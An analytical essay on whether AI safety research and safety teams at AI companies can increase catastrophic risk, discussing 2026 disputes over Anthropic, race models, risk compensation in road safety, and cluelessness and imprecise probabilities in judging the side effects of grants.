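The dispute centred on Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety company more than its rivals do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, publicly resigned, saying that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and “gambling with our lives” (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

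Two days later, Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained his own move from Anthropic to METR. He blamed competition for pushing every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is so damaging. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take their company's place if it stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if it carried on.

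Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found deep learning, went further in October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. But he thought safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's claim that it must reach self-improving AI first because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio has a stake in where researchers go, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire them to build AI that is safe by design.

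Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuse Anthropic of using “safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public” while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that suits it. Neither Benton nor Bengio rested his case on this kind of reassurance. The statement came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the Center's complaint that Anthropic warns about AI systems building better AI systems but pitches this to investors as a core advantage. The Center also says that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

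More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views may dislike Anthropic's reputation for opposite reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about whether that reputation raises the risk of catastrophe.

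In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the institute, says that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its products do now. She thinks the company is dropping the "veneer of safety" it once used to market itself. If she is right, it will be less able to give false reassurance in future.

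### The case for staying

Benton's colleagues gave him the simplest reason to stay, which is that someone who cares less would take over. People inside Anthropic have added that a careful company would achieve little by slowing down alone. Several competitors do not believe in the danger and would welcome a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious researchers. On this view, a careful company does more good by staying near the front and developing safety measures cheap enough for the others to copy.

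Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step argument for AI risk appeared earlier, decided that working inside an AI company was worthwhile. He left Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Critics of such moves say that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and that people can best restrain AI development from outside the companies because the companies have strong incentives to resist restraint.

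The replacement argument is weaker than it looks. If an equally good researcher would fill the post, leaving reduces the company's safety and credibility only a little, so the argument for staying depends on the replacement being less able or less concerned about the risk. But the better researcher also gives the company a more convincing safety team to show regulators. A researcher who claims that staying has a large direct effect should therefore expect to lend the company more credibility too.

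Whether that credibility does harm depends on how the researcher uses it. Evan Hubinger, who was Benton's manager at Anthropic, has said publicly that he thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone. A regulator who hears this from a senior safety researcher probably won't be reassured.

### How much reassurance has to change

Suppose that releasing a new model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that the company's safety team lowers this to 0.6%. The team also publishes its tests, which persuade a regulator to allow a release it might otherwise have blocked. If the chance of a block was 10%, the risk without the team would have been 0.9%, so the team lowered it by 0.3 percentage points. If the chance was 60%, the risk without the team would have been 0.4%, so the team raised it by 0.2 percentage points.

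Let *g* be the fraction by which safety work lowers the risk of a release, and *b* the chance that outsiders would have stopped the release if nobody had reassured them. The work does more harm than good if

*b* > *g*

This favors the critics, because it assumes that a block removes the danger completely and that the tests always persuade the regulator. Even so, the work does net harm only if outsiders would otherwise have been fairly likely to step in. Bengio himself doubts that governments will regulate enough in time. If they wouldn't do so whatever the companies' safety teams did, *b* is small, and reassurance can't reduce the chance of intervention by much. A critic can answer that years of safety branding have made *b* small. To settle this, we would need to know how much the branding has changed people's minds.

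### Evidence about trust

The events of 2026 are poor evidence on that question. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The statement published the day before did not deter investors. But they may have bought the shares because Anthropic's products sell well, and nobody knows what they would have paid if the company had no reputation for safety.

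*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon resigned. People may have listened to him because he had worked at Anthropic. If so, a job at an AI company can help someone warn the public. However, the heads of the leading companies also called for a slowdown that week, so Coxon's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

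Outside reviews can also hurt a company's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. METR's verdict of low risk for Anthropic's models will reassure readers who stop there, but it may not reassure those who go on to read its criticism of the company's report. Benton argues that voters and politicians will not support restraint while no one outside the companies can see the most advanced systems. If that is right, independent reviews could make *b* larger.

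The evidence on recruitment consists of individual careers. Coxon and Benton left Anthropic and Carlsmith joined it, but three careers cannot show how many people a safety team attracts or what those people would have done instead.

Researchers could measure part of the effect by giving two groups the same facts about an AI company, telling only one group about the company's safety team, and asking both how strictly the government should regulate the company. They could then compare the difference in trust between the groups with an independent estimate of how much safer the team makes the company's systems. The November statement contains no such evidence. The claim that safety work makes companies look safer than they are is plausible, but in this dispute it is supported only by argument.

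### Spending safety on speed

Suppose the chance that a new generation of AI causes a catastrophe is proportional to the speed at which developers build it, because haste leaves less time for testing. Research then halves the risk at any given speed. If developers respond by going 50% faster, the risk becomes

1/2 × 1.5 = 75%

of its old level. Only a doubling of speed would cancel the gain. If the risk was 10% to begin with, the direct effect is 5 percentage points and the side effect is 2.5, so the research still lowers the risk to 7.5%.

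Smaller improvements are easier to cancel. If research lowers the risk at a given speed by a fraction *g*, developers cancel the gain if they increase their speed by a fraction *g*/(1 − *g*). They would cancel a 10% improvement by going 11% faster, but would have to go ten times as fast to cancel a 90% improvement.

The result also depends on how steeply risk rises with speed. If risk rises with the square of speed, going 50% faster multiplies it by 2.25, so it ends up 12.5% higher than before even if safety work halves it. Going about 41% faster would cancel the gain.

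These sums show how large the response would have to be, but not whether developers would respond at all. If developers are already going as fast as their money, computing power and staff allow, a better safeguard cannot speed them up. It has more effect on their speed if fear of an accident or a promise to pause is holding them back. Such promises may not last in a race. *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, from the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments again.

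### A model of a dangerous race

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), works out when better safety would backfire. It models two states racing to use a dangerous new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3 and may rise by one level after each round. In every round, each state chooses whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how powerful a version to deploy.

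A state that deploys the strongest version of the technology it can build has the best chance of winning the race, but also the highest chance of causing a disaster that hurts both sides. A version one level below the state's limit is safer but more likely to fail harmlessly. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can win without danger. Each state therefore has a reason to wait, but its rival may win in the meantime.

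Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. If one state wins the race without a disaster, it loses nothing and its rival loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* the "enmity" between the two, because a state minds losing more when it hates its rival. Since *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

A simple case of the model has two states tied at level 2, with values taken from the paper. Each attempt with the weaker version has a 5% chance of disaster, a 45% chance of winning and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. An attempt with the strongest version has only a 5% chance of failing harmlessly. After each round, each state has a 25% chance of mastering the technology.

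Suppose that *e* is 0.3 and that the strongest version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. Both states can then settle on the weaker version, because neither gains by switching alone. Chance decides which of them tries first, with a 5% risk of disaster. Half the time that attempt fails harmlessly and the other state tries, which adds 2.5%, so the risk in one round is 7.5%. A quarter of the time both attempts fail, and there is then a 56.25% chance that neither has mastered the technology and they must repeat the round. The total chance of disaster is

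0.075 ÷ (1 − 0.25 × 0.5625) = 8.7%

Now suppose safety research lowers the strongest version's risk from 25% to 18%. A state that sticks with the weaker version has an expected loss of about 0.22, but by switching it can act first and reduce that loss to about 0.19. Its rival reasons the same way, so both switch. The total chance of disaster more than doubles, from 8.7% before the research to 18.9%. It falls below 8.7% only if further research lowers the strongest version's risk to about 8%.

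The same research helps if the two states are bitter enemies. When *e* is 0.6, both use the strongest version from the start, even at a 25% risk, because losing would be so bad.

| Risk of each attempt with the strongest version | Total chance of disaster, *e* = 0.3 | Total chance of disaster, *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.7% | 26.3% |
| 18% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

In this example, better safety backfires only when caution is holding the rivals back and the improvement is big enough to end that caution but too small to make the strongest version safe. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the rivals settle on the least dangerous stable outcome. At a 25% risk and an *e* of 0.3, there is another stable outcome in which each rival uses the strongest version because it expects the other to. If the rivals were already in that outcome, cutting the risk to 18% would lower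 the total risk from 26.3% to 18.9%.

The effect also depends on which version the research improves. Halving the risk of the weaker version, from 5% to 2.5%, while leaving the strongest at 25%, lowers the total chance of disaster from 8.7% to 4.4% when *e* is 0.3. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do more good by working on a less powerful version, or by waiting to share a result until it makes the powerful version much safer. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a tool based on related models, likewise calls safety research plausibly extremely important but questions whether technical work alone is enough.

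### Do AI companies fit the model?

Benton and Bengio describe companies that put speed first because they can't accept falling behind. In the model, such companies already deploy the strongest version they can, so making that version safer lowers the risk. More reckless companies have less caution to give up when safeguards improve. Critics therefore can't easily argue both that AI companies ignore the danger and that better safeguards will make them much bolder.

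The model's implications are more worrying when applied to a company that is holding back a system because it cannot control it, since a partial fix might persuade its managers to release the system. The model also has each state's research advancing at a fixed rate, which leaves out one way a company could use safety gains to move faster. It might release its AI systems as cautiously as before but use a new safeguard to let AI agents do more of its research unsupervised, and so reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

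Stafford and colleagues found that the most dangerous racer can be one that is behind but still has a real chance of winning. If enmity is high, such a racer may deploy its best version despite the risk created by its limited knowledge, and become more careful if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) partly fits this finding. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also took account of their opponent's last move. This supports the idea that competition makes people take risks, but it isn't evidence of how they respond when the risky option becomes safer.

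### Drivers and safer cars

Road safety has a statistical record that AI lacks, because cars crash often enough for economists to count the deaths. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices that the United States had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that the devices had not reduced deaths, because drivers took more risks and would have bought some of the protection anyway. Some of his data suggested that fewer people inside cars died but more pedestrians did.

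The worry that safety measures make people reckless was reasonable, and Peltzman had data to support it, but later studies found a much smaller offset. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as seat-belt laws came into force. They found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government's road safety agency had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless.

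Cars are an imperfect guide to AI. Most drivers are not racing anyone, and the police limit their speed. Drivers can also be hurt in their own crashes, so they have a reason to stay careful even with a good seat belt. AI developers compete for enormous rewards, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be other people. Competition makes AI developers more likely than drivers to offset safety gains by taking more risks. The effect of harm to others is less clear, because developers who don't care about that harm never held back because of it, so they won't speed up when safety work reduces it.

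Developers who hold back may do so because regulators, investors or their own staff insist on it. A safeguard could then make a company bolder by reassuring those people, and bolder still if it reassured them more than it should. Nobody has counted how often this happens at AI companies. Given the evidence from cars and the model, it is reasonable to expect developers to use some of the added safety to move faster, but a safeguard should usually still lower the risk. A donor has most reason to worry about a method that removes only part of the danger from a system that a company would otherwise withhold.

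## Do many small side effects cancel out?

A donor can identify some side effects of a safety grant, such as AI companies copying a training method it funded, and try to measure them. The grant also has many side effects that nobody will trace. For example, two strangers meet at a workshop it pays for and later start a company, and another attendee misses her train home. Any of these events might slightly raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe. Some will help and others will do harm, so they might cancel out.

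Side effects cancel *in fact* if the good and bad ones add up to almost nothing, which almost never happens. They cancel *in expectation* if the donor has no more reason to expect their total to be bad than good. The total may still be large, but it adds nothing to the grant's expected value. Some side effects do cancel in expectation, and that is enough for a donor who goes by expected value.

### Why the total grows

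Count a reduction in risk as positive, and suppose that each side effect is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Two independent side effects then add up to 2, 0, 0 or −2, with equal probability. The average of the squared totals is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2. Each further side effect adds 1 to this average, so for *n* side effects it is *n*, and the typical size of the total is √*n*. More generally, if each side effect has a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of *σ*, the total has a mean of 0 and a spread of

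*σ*√*n*

So four times as many side effects double the typical size of their total, and the risk of catastrophe depends on that total. People may expect the total to shrink because they are thinking of the average side effect, whose spread, *σ* ÷ √*n*, does shrink as *n* grows. This is why an insurer with many customers can predict its average claim.

Greaves uses this result, from the theory of random walks, to reject the idea that an act's unforeseeable effects actually cancel out. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), Gregory Lewis agrees that long-run effects are very unlikely to cancel neatly, and expects their net effect to be much larger than the short-run effects.

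Suppose a grant directly lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10 in a million and has 400 independent side effects, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a million. Together, the side effects have a standard deviation of 20 in a million, twice the size of the direct effect. The grant's expected effect is still a reduction of 10 in a million, but if the total follows a bell curve, the grant has about a 69% chance of lowering the risk and a 31% chance of raising it.

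| Number of side effects | Spread of their total | Chance that the grant lowers the risk | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 98% | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 69% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 54% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | just over 50% | 10 |

With enough side effects, the donor can do barely better than a coin toss at predicting whether the grant will turn out well. Greaves accepts that this is true of every choice between two acts, but does not think it stops people from comparing the acts' expected values.

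*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the difference with a story. A priest in the German city of Passau said his predecessor had once saved a boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. If the story is true, the rescue's side effects were vastly worse than one child's death. But as someone pointed out in the EA Forum's discussion of cluelessness, only a handful of the billions of children who have ever lived grew up to commit genocide, so the rescuer was right to jump in.

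### Bias and shared causes

The expected value in the table stays at 10 only because the side effects have a mean of exactly zero. Suppose instead that they have a slight common bias towards harm, so that each has a mean of −0.05. Anyone who looked at a single one would see a nearly even gamble, with a 52% chance of harm. But 400 of them have an expected total of −20, so the grant's expected value is

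10 − (400 × 0.05) = −10

Here, *d* is 10 in a million and *s* is 20 in a million, so the donor should turn the grant down. Bias matters more as the number of side effects rises, because total bias grows in proportion to *n*, while the spread grows only in proportion to √*n*. With 400 side effects, this bias and the spread are both 20, but with 40,000, the bias is 2,000 and the spread is only 200.

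If the donor knows only that the bias lies between −0.05 and +0.05, the expected value of the grant could be anything from −10 to +30. The direct effect outweighs the expected side effects only if any harmful bias is smaller than 10 ÷ 400, or 0.025. She would find it very hard to measure a bias that small. Even if she could trace all 400 side effects of a similar past grant, their average would typically miss the true bias by 1 ÷ √400, or 0.05, which is twice the 0.025 threshold. She would need to trace every side effect of 16 such grants to reduce the error to half the threshold.

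Side effects can also move together. If any two of the 400 have a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always move in step, the spread of the total is

√(400 × (1 + 399 × 0.05)) ≈ 92

instead of 20. The chance that the grant lowers the risk falls from 69% to 54%. The expected value is still 10.

A correlation like this usually comes from a shared cause. We can treat each side effect as the sum of a part unique to it and a part it shares with the rest. With a correlation of 0.05, the shared part has a spread of only about 0.22. But it is the same in all 400 side effects, so it contributes about 89 to the spread of the total, while the separate parts partly offset one another and contribute about 19. (Spreads combine through their squares, so the total spread is 92, not 108.) An insurer covering 400 houses faces the same problem. It can predict the average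 cost of kitchen fires, but a single flood may bankrupt it if all the houses stand on one flood plain.

For a safety grant, the shared cause, like the flood, might be a race between governments. Hundreds of the grant's side effects could depend on how governments respond when AI improves a little faster. Many of them would turn out slightly better than expected if governments regulate, and slightly worse if they race. A shared cause is therefore a bias whose direction the donor doesn't yet know. If she learned that the shared part was −0.22, a typical bad result, the grant's expected value would drop from 10 to about −79.

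### Benefits that survive the noise

In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2006) allows that small disturbances sometimes offset one another but says that we cannot count on most of them to do so. Greaves and Mogensen both count him among those who think unforeseeable effects tend to cancel in fact, which isn't what he wrote. Cowen argues that Europe today would be a very different place if Hitler's great-great-grandfather had bent down to pick one more daisy. This can be true even if most people don't matter to history, as long as a few do and small events decide whether they are born.

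Cowen's defence of judging acts by their consequences is closer to the claim that side effects cancel in expectation. He imagines that terrorists have infected a million American children with smallpox. Doctors have two experimental remedies. Each could cure between 300,000 and 600,000 children, and the doctors have a slight reason to think that one will cure more. Cowen thinks they should obviously use that one. Curing the children will change the distant future in ways that nobody can predict, but so will anything else the doctors do. The benefit to the children therefore still counts in favour of curing them.

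This argument is convincing for cases like Cowen's example. He specifies that the better remedy has no other apparent drawbacks, so its side effects could vary widely but have no known tendency to be good or bad. The dispute about safety work, however, is about drawbacks people can already see.

Cowen also thinks that size matters, because everything we do floats in a “sea of long-run outcome variance” and only large benefits stand out. He compares this to judging composers. Someone who thinks Beethoven and Mozart are roughly equal need not change her mind if a scholar finds one more short piano piece by Beethoven, but she probably would if he found fifty more symphonies as good as the Fifth. In the 400-effects example, size makes no difference if the bias is exactly zero, because the side effects then don't change the expected total, whether the direct effect is 0.1 or 10. Size does protect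 a donor against bias. A direct effect of 10 can offset a harmful bias of up to 0.025 per side effect, and a direct effect of 40 can offset up to 0.1.

A slight clue about something important can also be enough to settle a choice. Cowen borrows an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which Allied commanders in 1944 must choose between two landing beaches and have no idea which is better. Cowen adds that one beach would be better if a windstorm came. A windstorm is very unlikely, but with nothing else to go on, the commanders should choose that beach. Many defenders of safety work reason the same way when they say that research aimed at making AI safe has at least some tendency to do so. Their critics can use the argument too, because a slight tendency to speed up AI is also a clue about something important.

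### Is it reasonable to assume a balance?

Greaves's argument for cancelling in expectation relies on matching stories, one in which missing the train leads to a catastrophe and one in which catching it does. Lenman objects to such reasoning because it depends on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities deserve equal credence when the evidence favours none of them. The result then depends on how the possibilities are divided. Greaves gives the example of a book whose colour you don't know. If the possibilities are “red” and “not red”, the probability of red is one half. If they are ten different colours, it is one tenth. Similarly, if an unknown side effect must be either good or bad, the chance of harm is one half. But if the possibilities are that it makes AI safer, speeds AI up, makes companies complacent or alarms a rival country, and only the first of these is good, the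 chance of harm is three quarters.

Greaves replies that the unrestricted principle is false but some restricted version must be true. Researchers running medical trials often start from a “flat” prior, which treats the possible results evenly before the data come in. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing a doctor's interpretation of a test result. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction, but she thinks that cases with precisely matching stories clearly satisfy it. This seems right for the missed train, where the donor doesn't have to list every possible result and divide the probability among them because each story is matched by an opposite one.

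Other philosophers doubt that the match is ever precise. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's line between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. In Friederich's example, the match can fail because a passer-by may befriend the old lady. Small mismatches could matter a great deal, because the more side effects there are, the smaller the bias needed to outweigh the direct effect. With a million side effects, a harmful bias of more than 0.00001 per side effect would outweigh a direct effect of 10.

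A defender can answer that the donor doesn't know which way such a tiny bias would go. If she thinks it is as likely to help as to harm, her *expected* bias is zero even though the actual bias isn't. In the 400-effects example, if she considers every bias between −0.05 and +0.05 equally likely, the chance that the grant lowers the risk falls only from 69% to 67%, and the grant's expected value stays at 10.

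Two well-known arguments take this form, and DiGiovanni quotes both. MacAskill says that any action may do great harm by changing who is born over the coming thousands of years, but that this chance cancels out against the chance of doing even more good than expected, leaving only the effects people can estimate. Nate Soares applies the idea to "black swans", major surprises that nobody has imagined. If he has no reason to think that these make an event more or less likely, he leaves his probability for the event unchanged but expects it to move more in future, which widens the spread without changing the mean.

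### When a new side effect turns up

DiGiovanni rejects this step for consequences that people are unaware of. He argues that not knowing whether these are good or bad is no evidence that they cancel out. Assuming that they total zero is natural in simple cluelessness, as with the missed train, but in complex cluelessness zero is as much a guess as any other total.

He adds that the balance would not survive the next discovery. When people become aware of a new side effect, it should change what they expect of the ones they have not yet found. Suppose the donor starts with an expected bias of zero and a spread of 0.05 around it. She then discovers 20 of the 400 side effects, and they add up to −6. If she assumes that the other 380 cancel, the grant is still worth 10 − 6 = 4. But the 20 have an average of −0.3, which is some evidence that the side effects of such grants lean towards harm.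 By the standard Bayesian formula, her expected bias becomes

−6 ÷ (20 + 400) ≈ −0.014

where 20 is the weight of the new evidence and 400 (that is, 1 ÷ 0.05²) is the weight of her original opinion. The other 380 side effects then have an expected total of about −5.4, so the grant is worth 4 − 5.4 = −1.4, and she should turn it down.

Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's summary, called this great news. He said that if we have information about which way our estimates are biased, we should adjust them accordingly and act on the result. The donor did this when she moved from 4 to −1.4. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions, and that not knowing what the overall update should be is “fundamentally different from ‘no update’”.

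This could happen if, as he worries, people notice a biased sample of side effects. Perhaps the 20 that the donor found look bad because critics of AI companies publicise harms. If this accounts for the whole average of −0.3, the 20 are no evidence about the other 380, and the grant is worth 4. Or perhaps people who fund safety work notice benefits more readily, and the 20 look 0.3 better than typical side effects. Correcting for this doubles the apparent average to −0.6 and makes the grant worth about −6.9.

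Rahman could tell the donor to put a probability on each explanation and average the results. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the grant is worth about −1.4. If she thinks the one about critics is three times as likely as the other, it is worth about +1.3. The sign of the answer depends on the weights, and she may have no good reason to choose one set over the other.

DiGiovanni is right that a donor can't assume an exact balance once she has reasons on both sides. But he sometimes seems to draw a stronger conclusion from the size of side effects alone. In the EA Forum discussion, someone asked him whether he had ever done anything, even breathing, that he should have expected to have better total consequences than an alternative. He thought not, because the unintended effects of every action are much larger than the intended ones, and he endorsed the view that simple cluelessness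 does not really exist. Size alone doesn't support this. If an action has a direct effect of 10 and a million side effects that each have an expected value of zero, the side effects may add up to far more than 10 in either direction, but the expected total is still 10. DiGiovanni's conclusion also requires the side effects to lean one way or the other, for reasons that nobody can weigh, and this is much more plausible for some side effects than for others.

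### Which side effects a donor can set aside

One way to sort side effects is to imagine funding a thousand similar grants. Some workshop participants would miss their trains, but nobody would expect this to raise or lower the risk of catastrophe on balance. The same is true of chance meetings between strangers, delayed journeys and changes in which children are born. These are sensitive effects, meaning that small changes in circumstances could reverse them. A donor can set them aside because they give her no reason to fund or refuse the grant, even though they may turn out to matter more than anything she intended.

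If a thousand grants each helped companies to train better models, together they would clearly affect the pace of AI. Having many such effects doesn't make them cancel, because they share a cause. The same applies when grants make companies look safer, let them release systems sooner, alarm a rival country or train people who go on to build AI. Effects that share a cause can also be good, since the same grants may train many safety researchers, so the donor has to estimate both the good and the bad effects.

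She can at least estimate each cause once instead of listing everything that follows from it. Faster AI development would have thousands of consequences that nobody has thought of, but most of them would come from the lost time. If she can reasonably estimate how much time a grant would lose and how much risk each lost month adds, she has already counted many of them, though her estimate may be wrong. Instead of hundreds of separate side effects, she then has perhaps five or ten shared causes, which are too few for her to rely on the good ones to offset the bad.

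Two people in the EA Forum discussion disagreed in a way that fits this distinction. One compared giving a tenth of his income to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, with spending it on a holiday. He considered ways the gift could turn out worse, including that by staying at home he might fail to step on a butterfly that later caused a tornado, but found none likely enough to matter. The other replied that the recipients might eat more meat, which would mean more suffering on farms, and that a slightly larger population might speed up progress and so increase the risk from AI. A donor can dismiss the butterfly because going on holiday could cause a tornado just as easily, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the meat, because people tend to eat more of it as they grow richer, and that tendency would affect thousands of recipients at once.

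Side effects are hardest to judge when they share a cause nobody has thought of. Researchers had to discover that a safety method might make a race more dangerous, and there may be other causes like it. A donor can't assume that these side effects cancel out, because a shared cause could bias them all slightly in the same direction. She also can't assume that they are harmful on balance, because she may have overlooked ways in which safety work helps.

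Lewis's title suggests how the donor could divide her attention. He treats complex cluelessness as a matter of fragile credences, which are credences that new evidence would probably change. No amount of research would tell her whether a missed train makes a catastrophe more likely, so her credence will stay at about one half and she can stop thinking about it. But her credence that a grant will make a company complacent could change a lot after a few interviews with the people who decide when to release its models.

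## Does a large direct effect settle the choice when probabilities are vague?

Interviews could narrow the donor's estimates of *d* and *s*, but they are unlikely to reduce either to a single number. She can still conclude that a grant lowers the risk if every probability function in her representor agrees that it does. Let *d*(*P*) and *s*(*P*) be the direct effect and the net harm of the side effects according to one such function, *P*. Under the unanimity rule, funding the grant is better than doing nothing if

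*d*(*P*) > *s*(*P*) for every *P* in the representor

This condition is demanding because a single exception in the set defeats it. But the smallest *d* in the set doesn't have to exceed the largest *s*, because the two may come from different members.

### Ranges that move together

Suppose the donor puts the direct effect, *d*, between 5 and 50 in a million, and the net harm of the side effects, *s*, between −10 and +10 in a million, where a negative figure means that they help. If every combination of the two appears somewhere in her representor, the net reduction in risk runs from 5 − 10 = −5 to 50 + 10 = +60. The unanimity rule then favours neither funding nor refusing, even though *s* would exceed *d* in only about 1.4% of combinations if she drew them evenly from the two ranges.

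Now suppose the two effects are linked because both depend on how widely AI companies adopt the group's method. Wide adoption may do a lot both to catch dangerous systems and to help companies build stronger ones, while a method that is ignored does neither. Suppose the side harm is therefore never more than 40% of the direct effect. The smallest possible net reduction is now 5 − 2 = 3 in a million, so the grant lowers the risk on every member and the donor should prefer it to doing nothing. The side harm can reach 20 in a million, twice the worst figure in the unlinked case, but only on members where the direct effect is 50.

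A large direct effect, *d*, helps only against harms that don't grow with it, so in the linked case its size doesn't affect whether the choice is settled. If the harm can be at most 40% of the benefit, the choice is settled even if *d* is a hundred times smaller. If the harm can reach 120% of the benefit, no direct effect is large enough to settle the choice, and a larger one makes the worst case worse, since a benefit of 50 could come with a harm of 60.

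The baseline risk also links the two effects, because it multiplies most of both. Suppose the grant removes a thousandth of the baseline risk and its side effects add back 40% of that, but the donor can only place the baseline between 1% and 20%. The direct effect is then between 10 and 200 in a million, and the side harm is between 4 and 80. Since the same baseline applies to both, the net effect runs from +6 to +120. Treating the two ranges as separate would give −70 to +196, but the −70 comes from using a baseline of 1% for the benefit and 20% for the harm.

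Treating ranges as independent can therefore make a choice look more doubtful than it is. DiGiovanni let probabilities and values combine freely in his four-futures table, which he called a simplifying assumption. But links between the ranges don't always favour acting. If alignment turns out to be very hard, safety research may achieve little in the same case where losing a month does the most harm. Members on which alignment is hard would then pair a *d* of 5 with an *s* of 10, so the −5 would remain.

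The donor also needs a reason to believe the 40% figure, because one member with a ceiling above 100% could leave the choice unsettled. A harm outside the link, such as a rash public statement, could do the same if it added more than 3 in a million to the risk. But a ratio may be easier to investigate than either quantity in it. The donor can ask companies what they used earlier safety methods for, and she can learn from the answers without knowing the baseline risk.

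A grant can be better than doing nothing without being better than another grant. Suppose the linked grant is worth +3 on one member and +30 on another, while a second grant is worth −5 and +60. Only the linked grant is better than doing nothing on both members, but the unanimity rule doesn't rank it above the second grant, because the second grant does better on one of them. DiGiovanni raises this kind of case because people often look for "robustly positive" interventions, as if finding one were enough to decide what to do.

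### Other rules for choosing

The unanimity rule is only one way to choose with a representor. A cautious donor might instead compare the worst result of each option. In the unlinked case, funding could do net harm of 5 in a million, while doing nothing has no effect, so she would not fund the work.

She might instead weigh the best result against the worst. If *w* is the weight on the best, funding is worth

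60*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 65*w* − 5

This is positive when *w* is more than 1/13, so she funds the grant unless she puts over 92% of the weight on the worst result. With equal weights, funding is worth 27.5.

A more permissive rule allows any option that has the highest expected value on at least one member. Funding is best on most members and doing nothing is best on the rest, so she may do either.

| Rule | Unlinked: −5 to +60 | Linked: never below +3 |
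|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Neither is better | Fund |
| Worst case | Do nothing | Fund |
| Equal weight on best and worst | Fund | Fund |
| Best on some member | Either is allowed | Fund |

Whether the worst case favours funding also depends on what the donor measures. Suppose that on one member of her set of probabilities, the baseline risk is 20% and the grant lowers it by 60 in a million, while on another, the baseline is 1% and the grant raises it by 5 in a million. If she looks at the difference she makes, the worst result of funding is an increase of 5 in a million, so a cautious donor would not fund. If she looks at the total risk of catastrophe, the worst case is 20% without the grant and 19.994% with it, so a cautious donor would fund. Greaves and MacAskill's point about ambiguity favours the second measure, since they think altruists should care about how the world turns out.

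A rule that permits only options that are best on some member of the set of probabilities can rule out compromises. A half-size grant with half the effects is never uniquely best, because a full grant is better on every member where the work helps, and refusing is better on every member where it does harm. The unanimity rule permits the half-size grant. Thornley recommends choosing only options that are uniquely best on some member, and notes that the easiest of these to identify are extreme, such as giving all one's money to charity. If several options remained, he would try to pick the one that does best on the probabilities he would name if forced to.

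Equal weighting resembles the graded rule that Vinding (2026) defends in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. The graded rule is meant to avoid the sudden reversals of the unanimity rule. Under unanimity, the choice in the unlinked case would be unsettled if the lowest direct effect were 9.9, but the grant would be better if it were 10.1, and nobody could defend a cutoff that precise. The midpoint between best and worst would hardly change between the two. A commenter replied that each member of the set is just one admissible way of representing the evidence, so it makes no sense to call some members outliers or a corner of the set small. On that view, the 1.4% figure is meaningless.

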